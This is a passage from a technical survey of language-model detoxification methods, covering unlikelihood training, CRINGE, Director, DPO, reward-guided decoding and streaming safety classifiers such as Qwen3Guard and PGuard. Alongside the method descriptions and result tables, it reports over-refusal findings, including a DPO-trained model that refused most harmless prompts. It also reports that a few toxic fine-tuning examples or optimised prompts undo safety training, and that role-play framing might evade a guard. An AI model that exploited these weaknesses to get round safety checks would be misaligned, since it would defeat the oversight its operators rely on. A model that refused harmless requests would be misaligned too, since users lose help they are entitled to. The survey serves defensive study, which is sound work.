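The push on a bad token therefore equals its current probability. For any other token i, with probability p_i, the gradient is:

∂L_UL/∂s_i = −p · p_i/(1 − p)

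The minus sign means that training raises this token's score. The fraction p_i/(1 − p) is the token's share of the probability not assigned to the bad token, so the upward pushes on the other tokens are proportional to their current probabilities and add up to p.

Suppose that after "You are a" the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.5, "friend" 0.3 and "person" 0.2. The loss lowers the score of "idiot" by 0.5 and raises the scores of "friend" and "person" by 0.3 and 0.2. If training applied those changes directly, the probability of "idiot" would fall to 0.318, while "friend" would rise to 0.425 and "person" to 0.256. "Friend" gains slightly more than its proportional share because softmax exaggerates differences between scores.

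The loss therefore barely affects unlikely insults. An insult with a probability of 0.001 gets a push 500 times weaker than "idiot" does. That matters little for a single word the chatbot would hardly ever use, but an abusive message can make dozens of insults slightly likely at once.

The loss also doesn't control which token replaces the bad one. If the second most likely word had been "moron" instead of "friend", "moron" would have gained the most probability. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repeats an earlier criticism that unlikelihood training may promote rare or low-quality tokens. Judging from the gradient, rare tokens gain little from any one update, so a likely but equally offensive word seems the bigger danger.

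Penalising whole replies can also penalise harmless words more than toxic ones. If the model gives "You" a probability of 0.2 and "idiot" only 0.05 in "You are a complete idiot", the penalty is stronger for "You". Training on good text at the same time has to undo this.

### How CRINGE chooses a replacement

CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". For every token in a negative example, Adolphs and colleagues take the model's most probable tokens, leaving out the bad one, and sample an alternative from them according to their probabilities. Their experiments used the top five. The loss then trains the model to score the alternative above the bad token:

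L_CR = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

If p_alt is the alternative's probability, the loss pushes the bad token's score down by p/(p + p_alt), pushes the alternative's score up by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. In the example above, CRINGE would pick "friend" 60% of the time and "person" 40%.

The table shows how the push on a bad token changes with the token's probability. The CRINGE column assumes an alternative token with a probability of 0.3. The last column shows the push on the Director classifier head's score for the token, starting from a neutral safety score of 0.5.

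| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood | CRINGE | Director's classifier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

Each method has its own weight for negative examples, so values can be compared only within a column. Director's classifier head learns about a rare insult as quickly as a common one, because its score doesn't depend on the probability the language model gives the word. CRINGE still has little effect on very unlikely tokens, but it has more effect than unlikelihood training when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the best alternative has a probability of only 0.05, a bad token at 0.01 gets a push of 0.17 from CRINGE and 0.01 from unlikelihood training.

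CRINGE's weakness is that the token it favors over a toxic one may be just as bad. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the model to suggest reasonable words. After an abusive message, several of BlenderBot's top five tokens could be hostile, and CRINGE would then train the model to replace one insult with another.

### Training on the model's own replies

The "iterative" part of CRINGE addresses this weakness. It works as follows:

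1. The model trains on the original positive and negative examples.
2. It writes new replies to the prompts in the training data.
3. A classifier labels each reply as positive or negative.
4. The new examples join the original ones, and training starts again on the larger set.

If the model learned in the first round to replace one insult with another, the classifier can label the new insult as a negative example. The model's own replies also make better negative examples than comments written by strangers, because they consist of tokens to which the model gave high probability, and both losses penalize those tokens most. Adolphs and colleagues used two rounds at most.

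### The toxicity comparison

Adolphs and colleagues repeated Director's toxicity experiment with the same small BlenderBot, prompts and evaluation classifier. They also scored most of the systems with the Perspective API. All figures in the table are out of 100, and the last two columns give the share of replies that passed the Perspective test.

| System | Classifier accuracy | Generation F1 | Perspective, validation prompts | Perspective, test prompts |
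|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 59.4 | 15.9 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7 | 16.5 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Sigmoid-only model | 94.7 | 16.5 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Director | 95.2 | 16.4 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Director, two-parameter version | 94.4 | 16.2 | n/a | n/a |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 16.5 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9 | 16.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

Unlikelihood training cut the share of unsafe replies from about 41% to 13%, while Director and one round of CRINGE each cut it to about 5%. None of the methods lowered F1.

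The 99.9 for repeated CRINGE is partly circular, because the model had learned to satisfy the classifier that graded it, which had also labelled the replies for its second round of training. The improvement is probably real, since CRINGE also scored 99.9 on Perspective, which wasn't used in training. But Director scored 100.0 on Perspective on the test prompts, so this check doesn't show that CRINGE is safer than Director. Director's 100.0 is slightly odd, since it scored 97.7 on the validation prompts and no other system's two scores differed by more than 1.5 points.

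No people judged the replies for safety. In the original Director experiment, human judges found far more unsafe replies than the same classifier did, so all these systems' true safety rates are probably lower than reported.

Adolphs and colleagues retrained Director, and it did better than in its original test, where it scored 90.3, or 93.3 with label normalisation. They copied the scores for FUDGE, PACER and the reranker from the earlier paper without retraining those methods, so those scores could not improve.

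The two-parameter version of Director scored only 0.8 points below the full version, even though its safety scores normally can't change the order of the candidate tokens. Most of Director's benefit in this test therefore seems to have come from training the shared transformer on labelled text, and little from guiding the choice of words afterwards. The poor result of the frozen variant, which only guided word choice, also supports this interpretation.

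The sigmoid-only model's score of 94.7 also fits this explanation. That model replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token, so the push on a bad token doesn't shrink when other tokens are more likely. Unlikelihood training is the only method in the table whose push equals the token's softmax probability, and it did clearly worse than the rest. This is consistent with the weak push being the cause, but doesn't prove it.

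CRINGE's replies have the same flaw as Director's. When a user hoped that some people would die, both chatbots said they were sorry to hear it and asked about hobbies. CRINGE answered an obscene remark with an apology, followed by "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

The methods ranked somewhat differently on other tasks. For avoiding contradictions, the chatbot alone scored 79.3, compared with 92.3 for unlikelihood training, 94.7 for Director and 96.5 for repeated CRINGE. The researchers also trained a larger chatbot on the user ratings in FITS and measured word overlap with good human replies. On that measure, the standard Director scored 16.8, unlikelihood training 17.5 and CRINGE 17.8.

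### Why an outside test favoured Director

In the test by Zheng and colleagues, Director did far better than unlikelihood training and CRINGE. The decoding rule may explain much of the disagreement with Meta's results. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which considers only likely tokens, so a loss can keep insults out of replies by moving them out of the top few places. Zheng and colleagues sampled 25 replies per prompt and counted a failure if even one was unsafe. An insult that still has a 2% probability after training would almost never appear under beam search, but would appear in about 40% of sets of 25 samples. Unlikelihood training and CRINGE only weakly reduce the probability of such tokens, whereas a strong guide can suppress them.

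Zheng and colleagues also used hostile conversations instead of single comments and were promoting their own method, so decoding probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Still, a developer who plans to sample replies should be wary of results from beam search.

### Repetition

Unlikelihood training did better than Director at reducing repetition, the problem it was designed for. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium continue web text, always picking the most probable token, and counted repeated sequences of one to five tokens. Their repeat score gives longer repeats more weight, and lower is better.

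| System | Repeat score | Generation F1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 74.75 | 0.117 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 0.114 | 37.2 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 0.119 | 29.7 |
| Director, frozen | 34.27 | 0.110 | 37.3 |
| Director, best version | 20.50 | 0.115 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 with repeats blocked | 20.99 | 0.115 | 44.2 |

The two kinds of unlikelihood training differ in where the bad tokens come from. The token-level kind works on human text and penalises words that have already appeared, except where the human writer used the word again. The sequence-level kind has the model write a continuation and penalises the tokens in any phrase it repeats. As with CRINGE, training on the model's own mistakes worked much better.

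Shorter texts have less room for repetition, which makes every trained system here look better than it is. When Arora and colleagues forced one version of Director to write 52 tokens, its repeat score was 35.95, still less than half of GPT-2's. The best version of Director and sequence-level unlikelihood wrote texts of similar length, so comparing those two is fair.

Sequence-level training has to generate text during training, which Arora and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. Director's training data also came from text GPT-2 generated, but the researchers generated it once, in advance. Sequence-level training doesn't have to add much computation, though. Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 updates to fine-tune their own model this way. In their tests on GPT-2, the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 51% to 4%.

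Beam search with a ban on repeating any three-token sequence, shown in the last row of the table, did as well as Director, and the ban needs no training. No equally simple rule works for toxicity, as the failure of word lists showed, so learned methods have more to offer there.

### A fixed penalty or an adjustable head

A penalty stored in the weights adds no computation to each reply and, unlike Director's second head, needs no new software to generate text. But training fixes the penalty's strength. Li and colleagues found that adjusting this strength, α, controlled repetition smoothly and that only very high values raised perplexity, but each value required another training run. With Director, a company could use one model at a high guide strength in an app for children and at a lower strength for novelists. It could also lower the strength as soon as users complained that the chatbot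 avoided a harmless subject.

That flexibility mattered less in 2022 than it sounds, since the two-parameter version did nearly as well with little real guidance. It matters more if the developer samples replies or can't predict how strict the chatbot should be. A developer could also train a chatbot with CRINGE and then add a classifier head, although Adolphs and colleagues did not test the combination.

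A penalty stored in the model's weights is harder to switch off than Director's classifier, because removing it takes further training. Research from 2026 suggests that a small amount of further training is enough to remove it.

### From negative examples to preference training

Developers now more often train on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3. Its loss closely resembles CRINGE's. Writing σ for the sigmoid function, one can rewrite the CRINGE loss as −log σ(s_alt − s_bad). DPO uses:

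L_DPO = −log σ(β · [log(P(preferred)/P_ref(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P_ref(rejected))])

Here P_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β is a constant. Both losses train the model to favor a good option over a bad one. CRINGE compares single tokens and takes the good one from the model's own predictions, while DPO compares whole replies, both of which must be supplied in the training data.

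Xu, Lee and colleagues, also at Meta, adapted CRINGE to pairs of preferred and rejected replies by reducing its loss once the preferred reply is much more likely than the rejected one. They tested it on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following general instructions, using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. An automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% when it was trained with DPO and 47.7% with the original CRINGE. Much of the lead over DPO came from a second round of training, since DPO reached 53.6% when it also had a second round.

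A recurring question about these methods is where the freed probability goes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability mostly to the model's most likely output and away from nearly everything else. DPO is prone to this because a low probability for the rejected reply does not by itself weaken the push. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push in such cases, as the unlikelihood loss already does. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can also move probability from a preferred reply to one with the opposite meaning, and so weaken a model's refusals of unsafe requests.

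Recent tests show that preference training reduces toxicity in larger models, though the results depend heavily on the training data. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on a Llama 3 variant with 8 billion parameters, using prompts in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Like unlikelihood training and CRINGE, KTO needs only good and bad labels.

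| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 24.0% |

DPO's model refused most harmless requests, but the cause may be the training data rather than the loss. The researchers had pairs only for unsafe prompts, so the data included no safe prompts that should be answered. When they restricted KTO to the same data after fine-tuning, its refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. The small differences in toxicity also mean little. The fine-tuned model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet the toxicity detector flagged 9.8% of its replies, so most of the flagged replies must have been refusals.

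Unlikelihood training is still in use. In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) had language models write both a harmless and an extremely toxic answer to each unsafe request. They then trained the models with the ordinary loss on the harmless answers and the unlikelihood loss on the toxic ones. They skipped the opening tokens that the two answers shared, to avoid penalising harmless words. They report that this made nine open models safer while keeping them about as helpful.

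Penalties trained into a model's weights have proved easy to weaken. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) measured average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective. DPO lowered it from 0.51 to 0.22 for GPT-2 Medium and from 0.49 to 0.24 for Google's Gemma 2B. After further fine-tuning on just ten toxic examples, the scores rose to 0.36 and 0.30. Text that a program had optimised to provoke toxicity raised the DPO-trained GPT-2's score to 0.66, above its level before detoxification, but had little effect on Gemma.

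The researchers' own method, REPO, attaches a small classifier that scores each token as toxic or harmless, as Director does, but trains the transformer so that the classifier cannot tell the two apart. Toxicity fell to 0.21 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.22 for Gemma, and the optimised attack had almost no effect on either model. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples still raised the scores to 0.29 and 0.26.

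## Reward models as decoding guides for larger language models

As language models grew to tens of billions of parameters, retraining them became too expensive for many research groups. Researchers returned to using separate guides, which can stay small while the base model grows. The newer guides are mostly reward models, which score how good a text is and can therefore steer towards helpfulness as well as away from toxicity. They make large models less toxic with little extra computation, but the evidence that they match preference training is mixed, and some make replies noticeably less helpful.

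### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, built their guide, RAD, from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They replaced its language-model head with a single output that gives a text a reward from 0 to 1, and for detoxification a higher reward means less toxic text. The guide learned from two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. As in FUDGE, every prefix of a comment gets the rating of the whole comment, but later prefixes count for more:

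L = Σ_t t · (r_t − r)² / Σ_t t

Here r_t is the prediction after t tokens and r is the comment's rating. In a ten-token comment, the prediction from the full text counts ten times as much as the prediction from the first token, which is weak evidence of how the comment will end.

At each step, RAD scores the k most probable next tokens and samples from:

P(x_t) ∝ P_base(x_t | prefix) · exp(β · reward(prefix, x_t))

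Suppose that after "You are a" the base model gives "idiot", "friend" and "person" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. With a guide strength β of 10, "idiot" appears about once in 2,200 replies, while "friend" and "person" have probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20. With β at 100, "friend" becomes about 33,000 times as likely as "person", even though the 0.1 difference between their rewards may be noise.

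The reward model processes text from left to right, so it can cache its keys and values as the base model does. At each step, it then processes only the k new candidate tokens instead of k copies of the whole text so far. For a 100-token reply with 20 candidates per step, that means 2,000 tokens instead of about 100,000.

Deng and Raffel estimated how much arithmetic each method needs per token, relative to the base model alone:

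| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 3.4 | 1.03 |

By the same arithmetic, RAD would add about 26% to LLaMA 7B's computation. The PPLM figures assume one update per token, but PPLM's detoxification experiment used ten. RAD also has to store and copy cached values for all its candidates, which takes memory and makes generation slower than these estimates suggest.

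### RAD's toxicity and fluency

Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts study and generated 25 continuations per prompt. They also rescored the older methods' outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective, and this roughly halved the unguided model's toxicity score.

| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
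| GPT-2 Large alone | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 24.0% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training | 9.3% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 5.5% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| RAD, strength 30 | 2.6% | 12.7 | 0.84 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| RAD, strength 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.78 |

The perplexity figures overstate RAD's advantage over the older guides. Deng and Raffel took the older guides' figures from earlier papers, and the DExperts study had measured a perplexity of 25.5 for unguided GPT-2 Large, while Deng and Raffel reported 11.3. Relative to these respective baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and RAD, at a strength of 100, raised it by 21%. RAD also sampled from only 20 candidate tokens, which makes text more predictable. With 50 candidates, its perplexity at the same strength was 19.0.

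The toxicity result is better supported. RAD's figure was 0.4% with 50 candidates, so the short list of candidates doesn't explain its lead over DExperts.

The same small guide also worked on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, though less well. For LLaMA 65B, a strength of 100 cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 21.5% to 8.1%. A strength of 500 cut it to 1.9%, but perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6 and diversity fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Deng and Raffel suspect that the guide gave distorted scores because GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into tokens differently. They recommend building the guide from a small model in the same family as the base model.

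### From a safety label to a value function

RAD learns from human-written comments, so it predicts how people would finish a text. Mudgal and colleagues at Google instead trained a guide to estimate how well the reply will turn out if the base model finishes it. This estimate is called a value function, V. FUDGE's classifier tries to learn h, the probability of a safe ending, and V extends h to the expected value of any reward for the finished reply. The reward can measure helpfulness, length or anything else a reward model can score.

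Mudgal and colleagues prove that the best way to trade a higher value against a larger KL divergence from the base model, one token at a time, is to sample from:

P(x_t) ∝ P_base(x_t | prefix) · exp(λ · V(prefix, x_t))

This is RAD's rule with the value in place of the reward, applied to the whole vocabulary. They call the approach Controlled Decoding.

One way to learn V is FUDGE's, which labels every prefix of a generated reply with the final reward. Their own method, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later:

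V(prefix) = Σ_x P_base(x | prefix) · V(prefix, x)

Suppose the base model finishes "You are" with "kind" or "stupid" equally often. FUDGE's target for "You are" is 1 for one reply and 0 for the other, so the guide needs many replies to learn the average of 0.5. CD-Q's target is 0.5 every time, provided the guide already scores the two finished replies correctly. CD-Q can also train on text that the base model didn't write, because its target is an average weighted by the base model's probabilities. But CD-Q trains the guide on its own estimates, so an error near the end of a reply can spread to earlier prefixes.

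Mudgal and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using a reward model trained on people's judgments of which replies were more helpful and harmless. Steering each token brought little improvement over preference training, but steering in blocks worked much better. The base model writes several continuations of up to 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. Block steering clearly beat two preference-training methods but did not match a reranker that chose among complete replies.

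The value functions may have been too inaccurate. From pairs of finished replies, CD-Q's value function picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from and 50% for guessing.

Guides can also add to the gains from preference training. When Mudgal and colleagues applied block steering to a DPO-trained model, it needed 8 candidates per block to do about as well as the original model did with 32.

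### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

An approach that needs fewer resources is to use an ordinary reward model, trained on complete replies, to score incomplete ones. The decoder ARGS does this. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as replies got longer. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) attributes such failures to the mismatch between complete and partial text, and reports better results from training the reward model on partial replies.

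GenARM makes the reward model itself a language model. The reward for a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model, P_r:

r(reply) = Σ_t log P_r(x_t | prefix)

Training uses pairs of replies and raises the total for the preferred one above the total for the rejected one. The loss is DPO's without the frozen reference model. During generation, the decoder samples from:

P(x_t) ∝ P_base(x_t | prefix) · P_r(x_t | prefix)^(1/β)

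In GenARM, the guide strength is 1/β. The guide scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass, using the same kind of output layer as Director's classifier head. But GenARM applies a softmax instead of Director's sigmoid, so a rare but harmless word gets a low score.

In GenARM's main experiment, the guide started as a copy of the base model and the strength was 1. Before any preference training, this guide would square the base model's probabilities and rescale them, turning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Some of GenARM's effect may therefore come from favouring likely words, whether or not they are safer. DExperts avoids this by dividing one guide's probabilities by another's.

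Unlike Director's sigmoid, GenARM's softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a training signal at each position. GenARM also compares total scores for whole replies, so it doesn't have to treat every word of a bad reply as bad.

Both designs share a mathematical limit, which Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) analyse in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. A model's scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. If the internal state contains d numbers, the table's rank cannot exceed d, so every row is a mixture of at most d basic patterns. A rule that blocks particular pairs of first names and surnames could need more than d patterns. RAD does not have this limit because it runs each candidate through all its layers.

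The limit seems harmless for toxicity. Troshin and colleagues found that a table of rank below 256 could fit RAD's training data with little error. They trained a one-pass version to imitate RAD, and its balance of toxicity and fluency was similar on GPT-2 Large and on LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A version trained directly on the comments was slightly less fluent. They also pulled the scores of randomly chosen tokens towards a neutral value, as in Director's label normalisation, and this improved fluency. These results suggest that Director lost little by scoring all its candidates at once.

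### GenARM against preference training

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues compared several guides with DPO on LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 judged replies to 300 prompts for overall quality, including harmlessness. The last column gives the time to generate 128 tokens.

| Guide | Wins against DPO | Losses to DPO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 63.6% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 54.0% | 87.1 |
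| GenARM | 48.0% | 45.1% | 7.3 |

Transfer-Q is slow because it generates 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates before scoring them. CARDS repeatedly generates short segments until it finds a good one. GenARM is much faster, but its guide is as large as the base model, so it roughly doubles the computation, while DPO adds none.

The compute trade-off is better with a larger base model. A 7-billion-parameter GenARM guide steering the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 closed more than 70% of the gap between that model and its DPO-trained version on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. GenARM also beat a reranker with 16 candidates at every model size. AlpacaEval 2 didn't measure safety separately.

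GenARM can combine a guide for helpfulness with another for harmlessness, each with its own weight. An operator can then change the balance between them without retraining. *PARM* (2025) allows the same adjustment with a single guide that takes the desired balance as a setting.

### Harmlessness tests on newer models

A less favourable result for steering each token comes from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, then tested them on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each guide used a combined score:

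score = helpfulness − λ · harm

The researchers chose λ on 2,000 other prompts, looking for the smallest penalty that kept average harm below a set limit.

ARGS, CD-Q and a guide trained on partial replies all made Llama more harmless, but their replies scored lower for helpfulness on specialised reward models than the unguided model's. A reranker using the same combined score did better than all three and was competitive with SafeDPO, a version of DPO adapted for safety. Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model for helpfulness within a limit on harm, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The reranker has to generate many complete replies for each one it sends, whereas SafeDPO and Safe-RLHF generate only one.

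CD-Q was the strongest of the token-level guides, especially when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to its value function, since the other two guides either score partial replies with a model trained on full ones or give every prefix the same label as its full reply. They wrote their own version of CD-Q because no public one existed, and they did not test GenARM, so the results don't rule out a better token-level guide.

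Guides reduce helpfulness partly because they also change replies that were already safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, tried to limit this on chat models including Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small network uses the chat model's internal state to estimate the probability that the reply will end safely. The decoder draws a token as usual and accepts it if this probability, called its value, is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it tries another, and if every candidate fails, it takes the one with the highest value. Tokens above the threshold keep their relative probabilities, so small errors in their values have no effect.

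With a perfect value function, the threshold also limits how often the filter rejects a token in a reply that would have been safe. If the unguided model's replies are safe with probability s, the bound simplifies to:

share of safe replies disturbed ≤ [c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − s) / s]

If 84% of a model's replies are safe, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 19% of those safe replies, and a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 5%. Real value functions contain errors, so the researchers set the threshold using a separate set of safe replies.

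The table shows the share of replies judged harmless in one of the tests. The last column gives the share of safe replies that the filter was allowed to disturb.

| Prompts | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Allowed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter made replies safer, but at these settings it could interfere with about half or more of the safe replies. The comparison also puts Controlled Decoding at a disadvantage because it ran at a strength of 0.2, where a certainly safe token gains only 22% over a certainly unsafe one. In tests across a range of strengths, the filter's replies stayed closer to the unguided model's than those of the other guides and were about as helpful or better. Einbinder and colleagues report that the filter took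 about as much computation as the other guides, but they did not compare it with preference training. They also used the same Llama model to label the value network's training examples and to judge the final replies, so the harmlessness figures may be too high.

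## Token-level safety heads in chat models of 2025 and 2026

Director's classifier head scores every possible next token, so it changes what the chatbot writes. Most safety heads built in 2025 and 2026 score only the text written so far, and a program stops the reply when the score gets too high. Chatbots now show replies as they write them, so a filter that waits for the finished message would act after the user had read it. The newer heads catch most unsafe replies early and can take very little computation. But their false alarm rates vary widely between tests, and the program only stops the reply without producing a better one.

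### Stopping and steering

A head that only stops replies can be very small. SafeRI, described below, uses a head with 8,194 parameters, which converts 4,096 numbers from a 9-billion-parameter model into two scores, safe and unsafe. Director's head needed about 8.2 million parameters on a model less than a twentieth of the size, because it stores separate weights for every token in the vocabulary.

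Stopping a reply requires better-calibrated scores than reweighting tokens does. Director rescales its probabilities at each step, so an error that raises every candidate's risk equally has no effect. A stopping head compares one score with a fixed threshold, so the same error would cut off harmless replies. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the length of the reply. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting one off, independently of the others, about 10% of harmless 1,000-token replies would be stopped.

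### Qwen3Guard's streaming model

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers, in September 2025. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. One reads a whole message and generates a written verdict. The other runs as a separate model alongside the chatbot and checks text token by token.

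The streaming version has one head that scores the user's message once, at its end, and another that scores every token of the reply. Both choose between "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", a label for text that some services would allow and others wouldn't. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The guard flags a reply only if two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial, which prevents false alarms from a single odd score.

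Director and FUDGE gave every token in a toxic message the toxic label. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues instead looked for the token at which a reply becomes unsafe:

1. They cut an unsafe reply after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. The whole-reply guard labelled the completed replies. A prefix passed to the next check if at least 85% of its completions were unsafe or controversial.
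3. A much larger language model judged the prefix by itself, without guessing what would come next.
4. The first token that failed both checks became the boundary. That token and all later ones got the reply's label, and earlier tokens counted as safe.

Some requests lead to harmful text however the reply begins, so without the third step, a harmless opening word could get an unsafe label. In "You are a complete idiot", this procedure would probably label only the last word unsafe.

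### Accuracy and detection delay

The table shows average F1 for detecting unsafe replies, out of 100.

| Parameters | English, whole reply | English, streaming | 17 languages, whole reply | 17 languages, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

Judging partial text lowers scores by about two to four points. The averages overstate how well both versions would perform in practice, because they use the better-scoring mode, strict or loose, for each test set, whereas an operator would have to choose a mode in advance.

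To measure Qwen3Guard's delay, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe replies. The guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in 86.0% of the replies. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that the marked sentence is the reply's first sentence in 91% of cases. A guard that raised an alarm in the first sentence of every reply would therefore have scored higher than Qwen3Guard.

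Delay is a bigger problem when a chatbot writes out its reasoning before it answers. The guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 reasoning texts. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the loose, informal style of the reasoning.

### Rewriting after an alarm

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues connected the streaming guard to CARE, a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the guard raises an alarm, CARE deletes the unsafe part and prompts the chatbot to continue more safely, retrying up to five times. Like steering, this changes the reply, but only after the chatbot has written something unsafe.

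They also used Qwen3Guard's whole-reply version to train the same 4-billion-parameter chatbot by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for being both safe and helpful. The table shows the share of replies that a large Qwen model judged safe.

| System | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| With the streaming guard and CARE | 85.7% | 72.0% |
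| After training with the guard | 86.5% | 83.4% |

Training did as well as rewriting on direct answers and clearly better on replies with reasoning. It also adds no guard computation to each reply, while CARE made users wait for an extra 70 tokens on average, or 101 with reasoning. But CARE needs no retraining, and developers can replace its guard.

### PGuard: reading the chat model's own state

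A separate guard has to process text that the chat model has already processed. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the chat model's internal state. The Alibaba-led team published it in November 2026. Like the frozen variant of Director, PGuard trains only the added part.

PGuard takes the internal state from three layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at every token. The simplest version scores each token separately. Two other versions also keep information about earlier tokens, either as running averages or in a small recurrent network. PGuard reports the risk in each of 29 categories, and the operator decides whether to stop the reply, record the problem or do something else.

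PGuard slowed token generation by 0.82% to 2.26% on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a chat model with 122 billion parameters. Most of the engineering went into keeping this slowdown small. The program can update PGuard's memory at every token but compute a risk score only once every ten tokens, and it transfers scores without making the chat model wait. In the same study, running a second large model as a guard raised the cost of serving a chatbot to as much as 2.7 times the original.

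This saving doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. With a 9-billion-parameter chat model, PGuard's recurrent version scored an average F1 of 86.0 on replies. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model scored 83.0, and its whole-reply model of the same size scored 86.6. Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text.

The main drawback is that developers must choose layers and train a new PGuard for every chat model, even within one model family. They also need access to the model's internal state. Lin and colleagues tested only fixed sets of attacks, so it is unknown how well PGuard would work against people who adapt their attacks to it. Lin and colleagues suspect that role-play and fictional framing might get harmful text past it.

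### Escalating only the suspicious replies

Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are unsafe, and a guard catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 950 unsafe replies and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

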